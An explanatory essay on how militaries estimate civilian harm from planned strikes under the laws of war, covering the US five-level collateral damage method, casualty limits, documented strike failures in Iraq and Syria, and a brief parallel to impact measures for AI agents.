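# Collateral damage estimation when software chooses the targets, and what it teaches about limiting the side effects of AI

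## What is being weighed when a military estimates collateral damage?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the formal procedure a military uses to predict the civilian harm from a planned strike before a commander approves it. This harm is a side effect, meaning a consequence that is not part of the action's goal. It consists mostly of dead and injured civilians and damage to their homes and other property. Staff compare the predicted number of casualties with a limit, and the commander decides whether the harm would be excessive for what the strike should achieve. The procedure covers one proposed strike at a time. Software now helps propose strikes, sometimes in large numbers, and it is an open question how much checking each one separately still achieves.

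Suppose an air force wants to destroy a factory that makes rocket parts and is empty at two in the morning. Planners propose bombing it at noon on a Tuesday, when an aircraft is free. Staff estimate that the bomb will kill six civilian workers. The limit for the operation is ten, so the strike needs no higher approval, and the commander reasonably concludes that six deaths are not excessive given the value of destroying the factory. The strike goes ahead and six workers die. The same bomb would have wrecked the same machines at two in the morning and killed nobody, but no one estimated the harm from a night strike because no one proposed one.

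The six deaths achieved nothing, even though the estimate was accurate and under the limit, and a sensible person could defend the commander's judgement.

Attackers sometimes time strikes for when fewer civilians are likely to be present. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives two examples, writing as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in German-occupied territory on days and at times when nobody was at work. In 2003, United States forces in Iraq tried, where they could, to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. In the earlier case, the Allies chiefly wanted to spare their own compatriots, and they took no such care outside the occupied zones. Some factories in Germany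 were presumably also empty at certain times, but planners looked for such times only where they had a reason to spare the workers.

### Three rules and what they compare

The law on the noon strike comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules matter here (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977).

Article 51(5)(b) sets out the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack when the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of that comparison are forecasts, so whether a strike was lawful depends on what the attacker could have foreseen, even if it killed far more people than that or, by luck, nobody. The treaty sets no limit on the number of civilian deaths and no formula for weighing them against military advantage.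 Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats the rule as an instruction to those who plan or decide on attacks.

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also requires planners to take "all feasible precautions" when they choose the "means and methods" of an attack, so that it causes no incidental civilian harm, or at least as little as possible. "Means" are weapons, and Quéguiner counts the timing, location and angle of an attack among the "methods". In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb that missed would be more likely to fall in the river than on housing. Quéguiner also argues that a state need not buy precision weapons but must use the ones it already has wherever practically possible, but concedes that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the attacker.

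Much depends on how "feasible" is interpreted. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains that states usually take it to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. So the planners of the factory strike could lawfully reject the night raid if, say, it exposed the crew to much greater danger, but not merely because the noon raid was already proportionate. The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law as it applies to cyber operations, says that an attacker must take steps to reduce civilian harm whether or not the expected harm is excessive.

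Under Article 57(3), an attacker who could choose among "several military objectives for obtaining a similar military advantage" must pick the one that endangers civilians least. In Quéguiner's example, an attacker targeting an enemy telephone network must cut transmission lines far from any town rather than bomb the exchange in the middle of one, if cutting the lines would serve about as well. The duty would also apply if the air force could stop rocket production just as well by hitting an isolated substation that powers the factory. It does not apply to the choice between striking the factory at noon and at two in the morning, since both strikes have the same objective.

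These two duties belong to a wider set that lawyers call precautions, which also includes verifying that a target is military and warning civilians where circumstances permit. A commander can apply proportionality to a single proposal by judging whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the expected gain, but minimising harm and choosing the least dangerous objective both require a list of alternatives. The treaty does not specify how long that list must be or who has to draw it up.

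People can disagree about what counts as one attack. Suppose planners want to halt an army by destroying every bridge across a river. Quéguiner observes that the gain comes only when all the bridges are down, so each pilot's strike may look excessive on its own while the operation as a whole does not. Assessing the whole operation brings more military advantage into the comparison, but it still leaves out other ways of halting the army.

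### Who accepts the rules

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it.

A state that has not joined the treaty is still bound by some of its rules, including proportionality, because they are also part of customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Israel's Supreme Court applied proportionality as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Many recent wars have been between a state and an armed group rather than between two states, but the ICRC's casebook describes the rules on targets, proportionality and precautions as very similar, for the most part, in both kinds of war.

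The United States accepts proportionality and a general duty to take feasible precautions, but it has long refused to accept Article 57(3) as customary law. The Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* repeated the refusal, citing a single American statement from 1991 in support. That statement was also the only apparently contrary practice the ICRC could find when it concluded that the rule was customary.

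*The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection*, an essay on the national security law website Just Security, shows what the refusal permits. An enemy moves weapons to the front along Road A and then Road B, so destroying either stops the traffic. Road A runs through a crowded city, and bombing it would kill at least ten civilians. Road B runs through empty countryside. If ten deaths are not excessive for the military gain, an attacker who follows the 2015 manual may lawfully bomb Road A. Yet the same manual requires commanders to use the less harmful weapon when it would do the job equally well. It is hard to see why the law should require commanders to avoid needless deaths when they choose a bomb but not when they choose a road.

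In December 2016 the department revised the manual. A new section tells commanders to select the objective that endangers civilians least, "provided that all other factors are equal". Officials called this a clarification, and the manual still does not accept Article 57(3) as customary law. Just Security's essay *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* explains how much the proviso limits the duty. Military lawyers often teach the topic with the example of a railway, where an attacker can bomb a central station surrounded by civilians or cut the lines in the countryside. Under the older American view, the station remained a lawful target if the strike passed the ordinary tests, and staff had no legal duty to investigate alternatives. Under the revised text, they must choose the lines, but only if the options are otherwise equal. The duty lapses if cutting the lines takes more sorties, bombs or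 reconnaissance, exposes aircrew to more fire, or destroys less.

Several of those factors concern convenience, meaning how little time, surveillance and munitions a proposed strike requires from the attacker. On this reading, a modest difference in convenience can remove the duty to spare civilians. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, in the situation they were discussing, declined to count the preservation of the attacker's own forces as military advantage, and would consider it only when asking which precautions are feasible. Both approaches take the attacker's burdens into account, but only under the first can a more harmful target count as more valuable because it is easier to strike.

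The second essay makes a serious argument for the narrow American reading. A staff that had to consider every alternative before each strike might never finish, and its commander would risk prosecution over an option that somebody thought of afterwards. The worry about open-ended searches seems fair. The fear of prosecution is weaker, at least internationally, since, as the essay notes, breaches of Article 57(3) fall outside the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. But the argument does much less to excuse ignoring a night raid on the same factory, which a planner could think of in about a minute.

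### Where proposals come from and where someone checks them

Armed forces divide targeting into stages, and the details vary from one doctrine to another. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published versions into four phases:

1. Commanders set the goals of the campaign.
2. Staff identify targets, put them on lists and work out the best means of attacking each.
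3. Forces carry out the mission, which includes locating the target and striking it.
4. Analysts assess whether the attack worked.

The phases overlap in practice, and staff move back and forth between them. For targets that appear at short notice, forces use a quicker sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

A candidate is one proposed strike, with a target, a time, a place and a means. Most candidates take shape in the second phase, and those against fleeting targets take shape in the "find" and "fix" steps of the quicker sequence. The per-strike check comes next, before anyone releases a weapon. It consists of CDE, which works through several levels of increasing detail, and the proportionality review. The check has to follow the candidate because nobody can predict what an explosion will do without knowing the size of the bomb, where it will land and who is likely to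 be nearby.

Upstream selection is everything that determines which candidates reach reviewers, including the commander's priorities, which streets a drone watches, the order in which analysts follow up leads, and when aircraft are available. Reviewers can send a candidate back and ask for a smaller bomb or a later hour, and the duty to minimise harm gives them good reason to. In the factory case, they didn't ask for changes. They assessed the candidate as submitted, and the planners had already determined what would happen to the six workers by scheduling the strike for noon.

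Haste makes a search for alternatives less likely, and it can also weaken the assessment of collateral damage. Quéguiner, relying on Human Rights Watch, reports that in Iraq in 2003 this assessment usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance. When targets emerged suddenly, staff lacked the time to assess collateral damage precisely, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

Software can be used at either point. A decision-support system finds, ranks or assesses possible targets for the people who formally decide. Wolf notes that such systems may propose targets and also calculate an attack's expected collateral damage. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied Israel's reported use of these systems since October 2023 and concluded that they increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets. Those steps come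 before the collateral damage check, so a system can change what the check achieves without changing its rules.

### Keeping accounts of side effects

In CDE, someone estimates in advance the harm a strike will cause that is not part of its goal. If the goal is to put the factory out of action, that harm is the death of the people inside. The estimate is then compared with a limit, which United States documents call the noncombatant casualty cutoff value (NCV). If the estimate is too high, a more senior person may still approve the strike, so exceeding the limit moves responsibility up the chain of command rather than ruling the strike out. The limit is a number of people, so it leaves out damage to homes and other civilian objects, which the treaty counts along with deaths and injuries.

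AI researchers have proposed something similar called an impact measure, a penalty in an AI agent's objective for changing the world more than its task requires. To use one, designers have to choose a baseline, the state of affairs to which they compare an action's result.

The choice of baseline matters for the factory too. Under proportionality, a commander compares the noon strike with leaving the factory alone. By that comparison, the strike kills six people and removes a source of rockets. If the baseline is instead bombing the factory at two in the morning, the noon strike kills six more people and gains nothing.

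## How does the procedure turn a planned strike into a number?

The United States military sets out its method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the country's most senior officers, numbered CJCSI 3160.01B, which the Defense Department has since released. The Joint Chiefs replace it every few years. The 2009 edition superseded a 2007 manual, and later documents cite a 2021 edition, 3160.01D.

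The newest edition appears to be 3160.01E, dated July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites it but tells students to read it on a site for military and government users, so outsiders have to work from the 2015 text. Specific figures may have changed since then, but the structure probably hasn't, because the school still teaches the same five levels and casualty worksheet.

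The course lasts five days, and students must score at least 80 per cent on both a practical and a written exam. Their own unit must then also certify them before they can estimate collateral damage from real strikes. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and one at a NATO centre in England, teach the American method from the same material.

### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that staff must answer before anyone attacks a target:

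1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, civilian buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage to them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive for the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

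Trained analysts do the work on hazards, alternatives and casualties. Other staff identify the target, and the commander judges whether the harm is excessive.

The procedure covers a fairly narrow range of alternatives. The instruction authorises five techniques for reducing harm, all of which concern how a weapon detonates, how it approaches, where it lands or what stands between it and the civilians. Analysts account for the time of the attack only at the last level, when they count people. The calculation leaves out whether another target would serve equally well, which is consistent with the American refusal to accept Article 57(3) as customary law.

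The Joint Chiefs of Staff also write that the method "should not be construed as state practice with respect to customary international law". The disclaimer guards against the possibility that decades of cautious practice would help make the procedure legally obligatory.

### Drawing the hazard area

An analyst starts with a weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. A technical group calculates these radii from weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models, and publishes them in tables.

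Each radius combines the reach of the warhead with an allowance for error, since the weapon may miss and the target may not be exactly where the map shows it. For each kind of error, the tables use the distance that covers 90 per cent of cases, then combine the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of weapons land within 3 metres of the aim point and 90 per cent of targets lie within 4 metres of their mapped positions. The total error is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. The technical group rounds the final radius up.

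The analyst measures the radius outwards from the edge of the target, or from the aim point, to get a hazard area, and then finds everything civilian inside it. Buildings of every size count, and the analyst may ignore only those that nobody could live in, such as animal pens and houses without roofs. Satellite or aerial images should be no more than 90 days old, although a city at war can change a lot in that time. A commander can accept images up to 180 days old if nothing suggests that the area has changed.

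### Five levels, and where the analysis stops

Analysts repeat this comparison at successive levels. Each level uses more information about the weapon and its surroundings, and usually a smaller hazard area.

| Level | What the analyst tests | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon in the American inventory? | Almost any conventional weapon, without restrictions |
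| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of precision-guided weapons as a class? | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of one particular warhead? | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | A particular warhead, with tighter conditions on its use |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties would the strike cause? | The strike as analysed, at times when the casualty estimate is within the limit |

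If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level. A high result at the first four levels therefore does not block the strike. Only Level 5 can produce a final answer of high.

Some targets need a casualty estimate regardless of the results at the other levels. They include targets near which the enemy has placed civilians as human shields, by force or by deception, some targets that could release toxic or radioactive material, and "dual-use" targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes. Any facility that civilians operate counts as dual-use, so the rocket factory described earlier would qualify. Without more specific intelligence, an American analyst would treat everyone inside it as a civilian.

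"Low" is defined by numerical thresholds. At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept a risk of serious wounds below 10 per cent for an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that incapacitates someone and needs treatment at a medical facility. At level 4, the threshold is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby civilian buildings from the blast. The reasoning is that people indoors have some protection from fragments, so the main danger to them is the building collapsing.

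A strike with a low result can still carry some risk. If twenty people stood just outside the radius at level 3, each could face a risk of serious wounds of just under 10 per cent, so on average nearly two of them could be seriously wounded. No analyst would fill in a casualty worksheet for them. The true risk is probably lower in most strikes because of the allowance for error.

The stopping rule matters more than the exact thresholds. The instruction gives the goal of levels 3 and 4 as a low estimate with few tactical restrictions. In optimisation terms, the analyst minimises restrictions on the attacker while keeping expected harm below a ceiling. The legal duty to take precautions is roughly the opposite, since it requires the least harm among the feasible options. Once a strike has a low estimate, the method gives the analyst no reason to check whether a different weapon or hour would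 be safer still, so the accepted strike may be much more harmful than the safest feasible one.

A sensible reason for stopping early is that restrictions can make a weapon less likely to destroy its target or expose the crew to more danger, and the Joint Chiefs want commanders to balance those risks against the risk to civilians. Stopping early also usually does little harm at the first four levels, because a low result there means the analyst found nothing civilian in the hazard area. But at level 5 the analyst already knows that civilians are in danger, and "low" means only that their number is within the limit.

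### Counting people

At level 5, the analyst lists every civilian building or outdoor space that remains in the hazard area. For each building, the analyst multiplies length, width and number of floors to get the total floor area. The analyst then estimates, to the nearest 5 per cent, how much of the building the hazard area covers, and multiplies the floor area by that percentage to get the affected area in square feet.

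The casualty estimate for that building is:

**casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table for the country or region that lists homes, schools, hospitals, restaurants, religious buildings and other types of building. Each type has one figure for day, one for night and one for special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a United States government research centre, produces the tables. The figures are standard maximums based on how people in the region normally use such buildings, and an analyst with better local intelligence can replace them.

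The casualty factor is the fraction of those people likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. The analyst uses 1.0 for people outdoors, for people in the affected part of a dual-use target, and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for a building that touches only the outer half. The analyst then sums the results for all the buildings, adds any human shields and any casualties specialists expect from toxic releases or flooding, and rounds up.

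The instruction's glossary defines "casualty" to include both deaths and injuries. An estimate of eight therefore means eight people killed or injured, and the formula cannot give separate figures for each.

Here is an example with invented densities. The target is a weapons workshop next to a two-storey block of flats, 100 feet long and 40 feet wide. The block's total floor area is 100 × 40 × 2 = 8,000 square feet. The hazard area covers half of it, so the affected area is 4,000 square feet. Many residents are out during the day, so the density is 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night. The block reaches into the inner half of the radius, and the casualty factor is 1.0.

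- By day, the estimate is (4,000 / 1,000) × 2 × 1.0 = 8 casualties.
- By night, it is (4,000 / 1,000) × 6 × 1.0 = 24 casualties.

With a casualty limit of 10, the day estimate passes and the night estimate fails. The analyst records the strike as low with the restriction "Day attack only". This restriction is useful because it rules out the hours when the strike would hurt three times as many people.

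With a limit of 30, both estimates pass and no time restriction applies. The flats, the residents and the bomb are the same as before, so a night attack would still hurt 16 more people than a day attack, but the method no longer requires a commander with an aircraft free at midnight to wait until morning. The written result shows both figures, so a commander who wants to spare the residents can see that a day attack would hurt fewer of them, and the legal duty to take precautions still applies.

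The same thing would happen with the rocket factory. An American analyst would have filled in both columns, and might have found six casualties by day and none by night. With a limit of ten, the noon strike would still have passed without a time restriction. So the worksheet can show that a strike at another hour would cause fewer casualties, but the decision rule restricts the timing only when the estimate for the worse hour exceeds the limit.

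The casualty factor can matter as much as the hour. If the flats stood slightly further away and touched only the outer half of the radius, the factor would fall from 1.0 to 0.25. Even with the same affected area, the estimates would drop to 2 by day and 6 by night, and a limit of 10 would no longer restrict the strike. Real danger doesn't fall by three quarters at a line on the ground. This sudden drop keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do on a calculator, which is a reasonable aim, but it means that small measurement errors can change the estimate a great deal.

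The total also covers only one target. The worksheet has no line for other strikes on the same street or on the same night. Ten strikes estimated at eight casualties each would add up to eighty, but under a limit of ten per strike, none of them would need higher approval.

### What happens above the limit

A strike is "high" at level 5 when the estimates for every available period exceed the limit. An estimate equal to the limit counts as low. For a high strike, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless one of them has delegated that authority. The target also goes through a separate review for sensitive targets.

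The limit itself, the noncombatant casualty cutoff value, appears in the rules of engagement for each operation, not in the instruction. The Secretary of Defense or the President normally sets it, and if they don't, the commander responsible for the region may do so. Who has the authority to approve strikes above the limit matters at least as much as the figure. With a limit of ten and no delegation of that authority, a strike expected to cause eleven noncombatant casualties goes to Washington for approval. If a local general holds the authority, the strike may not need to go to Washington.

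Comparing the estimate with the limit does not settle whether a strike is proportionate. Eight casualties may be excessive if the workshop contains only a few old rifles, and a strike well above the limit may be lawful if the target is important enough. The Joint Chiefs treat the estimate as one input among several and accept that military objectives, legal considerations or risk to friendly forces may outweigh it. They also tell commanders not to use the method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

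The French military also seems to hold that the procedure should inform a commander without binding one. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from its joint doctrine centre, CICDE, presents the method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

### Estimates in a hurry

The full analysis normally takes place in an operations centre. When a target may soon disappear, the people directing or flying the attack can make a "field" estimate instead, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" and acknowledge that it can increase the risk. They want at least one certified analyst in the chain of approval and don't normally allow level 4 analysis in the field.

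Time pressure changes how a strike is checked. A commander approving a strike on a fleeting target may rely on a spoken judgement instead of the worksheet used for a planned strike.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about the limits of the method. An estimate omits several sources of harm:

- **Passers-by.** Analysts don't count people walking down the street or driving past if nobody can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. They do have to count crowds that intelligence can predict, such as spectators at a football match.
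- **Secondary explosions.** A bomb may set off ammunition or fuel at the target. The method leaves this out because nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage. For an ammunition store beside a block of flats, the omission could matter more than everything in the formula.
- **Malfunctions and unexpected errors.** The method assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed. It also leaves out changes that a crew makes to the attack on its own judgement.

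The tables also assume rolling ground and soft soil, so the hazard may extend significantly further on flat, open land. At level 4, analysts assume that most indoor injuries come from the building collapsing, but the Joint Chiefs note that debris thrown by a blast, whose effects nobody had calculated for the tables, has also proved a significant danger in real operations.

Troops don't need a formal estimate before firing a tank's main gun, a heavy machine gun or an aircraft cannon of up to 105 millimetres, although proportionality still applies. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land rather than from each round's explosive power.

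These gaps mostly make the estimate too low. Other choices raise it, including the rounded radii, the maximum population densities and the assumption that everyone in some buildings becomes a casualty. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as conservative overall. That is true only if the errors that raise the estimate are larger than the ones that lower it, and checking this requires comparing estimates with records of what happened after real strikes. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study called for that comparison in 2010 and a follow-on study did so again in 2018.

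Under the instruction, staff must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and neither analysts nor commanders should mistake the values for "ground truth". This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the next step is to compare the number with a limit. With a limit of 10, a strike with an estimate of 11 goes to a higher authority, even though one family coming home early would be enough to make the difference.

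The most serious problem, misidentifying the target, arises before any of this arithmetic. In a footnote to the question about identifying the target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that, according to feedback from operations, this causes most collateral damage incidents. The analyst has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but other people are mainly responsible for identifying it. The 2015 edition reworded the question to make this clear.

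Suppose intelligence staff mistake a family home for a weapons store that only fighters use. The analyst draws the hazard area around the house, looks up the densities and counts the neighbours correctly. But the worksheet has a line for the target itself only if someone has classed it as dual-use. Nobody has, so the estimate leaves out the family inside.

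## What does the casualty limit mean, and how good are the estimates?

The United States military set casualty limits for about sixteen years and then stopped. Its collateral damage instruction includes a limit in the 2015 edition but not in the 2018 edition.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, described the origin of the limit to Defense Daily. In October 2001 he headed the cell that ran Predator drone operations over Afghanistan. On the first day of the war, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar with four people around him. Gersten was sure the four were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida replied that nobody could prove it, and the general in charge held fire. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

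A few months later Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, the purpose was to let a commander say that the limit was six, only four people were nearby, and the lawyers could stand down. With a limit of six, the commander would not have needed to know whether the four were bodyguards or civilians. On this account, the limit began as permission to strike, not as a way of sending hard cases to someone more senior. Gersten is not a neutral source, because he resented the lawyers' part in these decisions and also thinks little of the limits.

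The casualty limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most Islamic State targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the military relaxed its rules of engagement at the end of 2016. The limit also varied with the target's importance. Gersten recalls a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. General figures for the war in Afghanistan are harder to find.

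Under a limit of zero, strikes that endangered civilians needed approval from someone more senior, and in practice that could be a formality. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, sometimes wanted to carry out strikes that needed a limit of 14 or 15. He would wake General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, and "100 times out of 100", he says, Austin told him to do what he thought best. When there was more time, the discussion could take hours.

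Other officials described a stricter rule to Azmat Khan, whose investigation of the air war appeared in the New York Times in December 2021 and is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They said the military would discard a target if the estimate exceeded the limit. Both accounts could be true of different targets, since a planner with a long list may drop a strike that would require calling a general.

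### What replaced the limit

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using limits in 2018 because it had not found them "either effective or useful". It did not replace them with another number.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting chief who later advised the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, says that "civilian harm mitigation" replaced the limit. He means a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them and learning from the results. In 2022 the Pentagon turned much of this into an action plan with 11 objectives, which Garlasco told The Intercept (2022) was the first standard for civilian harm to cover the whole department. The Stimson Center (2024) reports that by October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department has since cut staff.

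All this may well do more for civilians than a limit did, but none of it automatically sends a particular strike to a more senior officer, as the limit did. The editions since 2018 presumably define a "high" result some other way, but they are not public, so outsiders can't see what sends a strike to a more senior officer now.

### What the number does to the price of harm

The limit is meant to decide who judges a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A commander who treats it as a permission is in effect using this price list:

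- **Estimate at or below the limit:** the expected casualties cost nothing.
- **Estimate above the limit:** no military gain is large enough to pay for them.

On these terms, planners had no reason to move the noon strike on the rocket factory to two in the morning. The target's value makes no difference either. A limit of ten permits a strike on a nearly worthless target with an estimate of ten casualties, but rules out a strike that would end a siege if the estimate is eleven. Under the law, by contrast, every expected casualty weighs against a strike, and a larger gain can justify more casualties.

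If a new missile cuts the casualty estimate for a typical strike from 12 to 6, a military with a limit could use the missile to hurt fewer people, or to make strikes that the limit used to stop. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who has studied civilian casualties for years, told Khan that the United States did the second, saying of its precise weapons, "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians."

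A limit of zero allows no expected civilian deaths, but it gives staff a strong incentive to produce an estimate of zero. In June 2015 the coalition against Islamic State planned a night strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, north of Baghdad. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes with no expected civilian casualties. According to the military's own investigation, staff kept changing the choice of munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. Families who had fled fighting elsewhere were living in abandoned houses nearby. The strike set off a secondary explosion with a shock wave that travelled more than 750 feet, and as many as 70 people died.

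The procedure exists so that planners can change the weapon until the estimate falls, which usually helps civilians. This approach failed at Hawija because the method leaves out secondary explosions, which were the main danger in bombing a factory full of explosives.

### Does a number help commanders think?

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights before joining Human Rights Watch, defended the limit to Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without one, nobody has to discuss, before a campaign begins, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, said that people who fight from the air are too far from the population to sense what they are doing to it. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. This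 effect is plausible but hard to establish from the American record, because the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, when the fighting in Mosul was intensifying and civilian deaths would probably have risen anyway.

Commanders wanted flexibility. Gersten objected that fixing a number in advance leaves out the confusion and split-second timing that officers spend whole careers learning to handle. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to the limit of zero. He pointed out that it goes well beyond what the law requires, and argued that it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That harm is serious, and the casualty estimate doesn't include it. But it is an argument for a higher limit or quicker approvals, not for having no limit.

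The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey also dislikes these numbers, but for nearly the opposite reason. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that proportionality requires judging each case in its context, and that a fixed benchmark turns this judgement into a calculation that commanders merely endorse. She also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears even when later information supports a different one. A precise-looking number can make a moral and legal question seem settled. She expects decision-support systems to worsen these problems by producing more such figures, faster.

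Dorsey's paper describes risks but doesn't measure how commanders behave with and without a limit. Her worry fits Gersten's story about the conference, where the number was meant to end an argument. Her worry also applies to the casualty estimate, which can anchor a commander whether or not there is a limit. Dropping the limit in 2018 therefore did little to meet her objection, and it removed the one thing Holewinski valued.

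Both women want commanders to deliberate, so they disagree less than it seems. Whether a limit helps seems to depend on how high it is and what review a strike above it gets. A low limit backed by a real review makes people discuss strikes they might otherwise simply approve, whereas a limit of 30 makes it easy to avoid discussing a strike expected to hurt 25. Gersten's calls to Austin weaken Holewinski's argument because they always ended in approval, though having to wake a four-star general probably discouraged some requests.

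Garlasco had a more basic objection to the limit. He asked what use it is to compare the estimates with anything if nobody knows whether they are any good. When he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team took its population figures from old censuses.

### Nobody has scored the forecasts

In principle, researchers could easily test the estimates by comparing predicted and actual casualties in a large sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. No such study appears to be public. The 2018 study that Lewis co-wrote, which Defense Daily quotes, found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data".

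A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that so many things affect civilian casualties that it is generally impractical to isolate how well one estimation tool works. Isolating the tool's effect matters for working out how many lives it has saved, but checking its forecasts only requires comparing them with what happened. Lewis replied that the statistics were practical and necessary, because he and his colleagues could see that predictions and outcomes differed. The statistics might also help the military by showing that the method overestimates harm in some situations.

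No proper test exists, so the best evidence comes from strikes that went wrong. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Times reporters also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. For 35 of the credible ones, they found both the exact place and surviving witnesses.

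The table gives the main causes. They overlap, because several things can go wrong in one strike.

| What went wrong | In the military's files | At the sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Forces mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Forces did not detect civilians who were there | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
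| The strike set off other explosives or fuel | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon was on its way | More than half of credible cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure |

These percentages show how estimates fail, but they can't show how often, because every file began with a report or suspicion of harm and the Times could visit only some of the places. American forces carried out more than 50,000 strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and nobody knows how often the estimate was right. Most strikes in the campaign were arranged within minutes or hours, and staff often relied on a quick look at live video, in some cases only 11 seconds of it. Many of those strikes had no completed worksheet to test.

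### Wrong about the people more than the bomb

Weapons testing can show what share of nearby people a bomb is likely to hurt. But if staff believe nobody is there, they will estimate zero casualties, however well they understand the bomb.

Most of the failures Khan describes were errors in estimating how many people were at the target. American bombs nearly always hit what they were aimed at. In July 2016 they hit three "staging areas" outside the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, where the military believed it had killed 85 fighters and no civilians. It later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died. The Times collected names and concluded that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers, who had gathered in four houses to escape the fighting.

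Careful planning did not reliably prevent this. By early March 2016, officials had spent weeks studying a suspected chemical weapons plant in the Yabisat district of Mosul. Their video showed ten children playing near the target. They decided that the children only passed through during the day and that a night strike would spare them. A representative of the United States Agency for International Development objected that parents in a war zone were unlikely to let their children wander far, so the families probably lived there. The officials overruled her. The strike killed 21 people who had sat down to dinner together. The military's review praised the decision to attack at night as going beyond what the law required.

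Misidentifying the target undermines the procedure more, because the people who die may be the ones staff counted as the target. Among the sites the Times visited, these errors were as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. In January 2017, for example, a planned strike on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in East Mosul killed 16 people in what turned out to be three civilian homes and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched.

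When a strike causes secondary explosions, planners have failed to predict the blast, and often they have also failed to see people nearby. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in West Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians sheltering inside died. According to Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres, so staff made no estimate just before the strike. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused had he known about the civilians.

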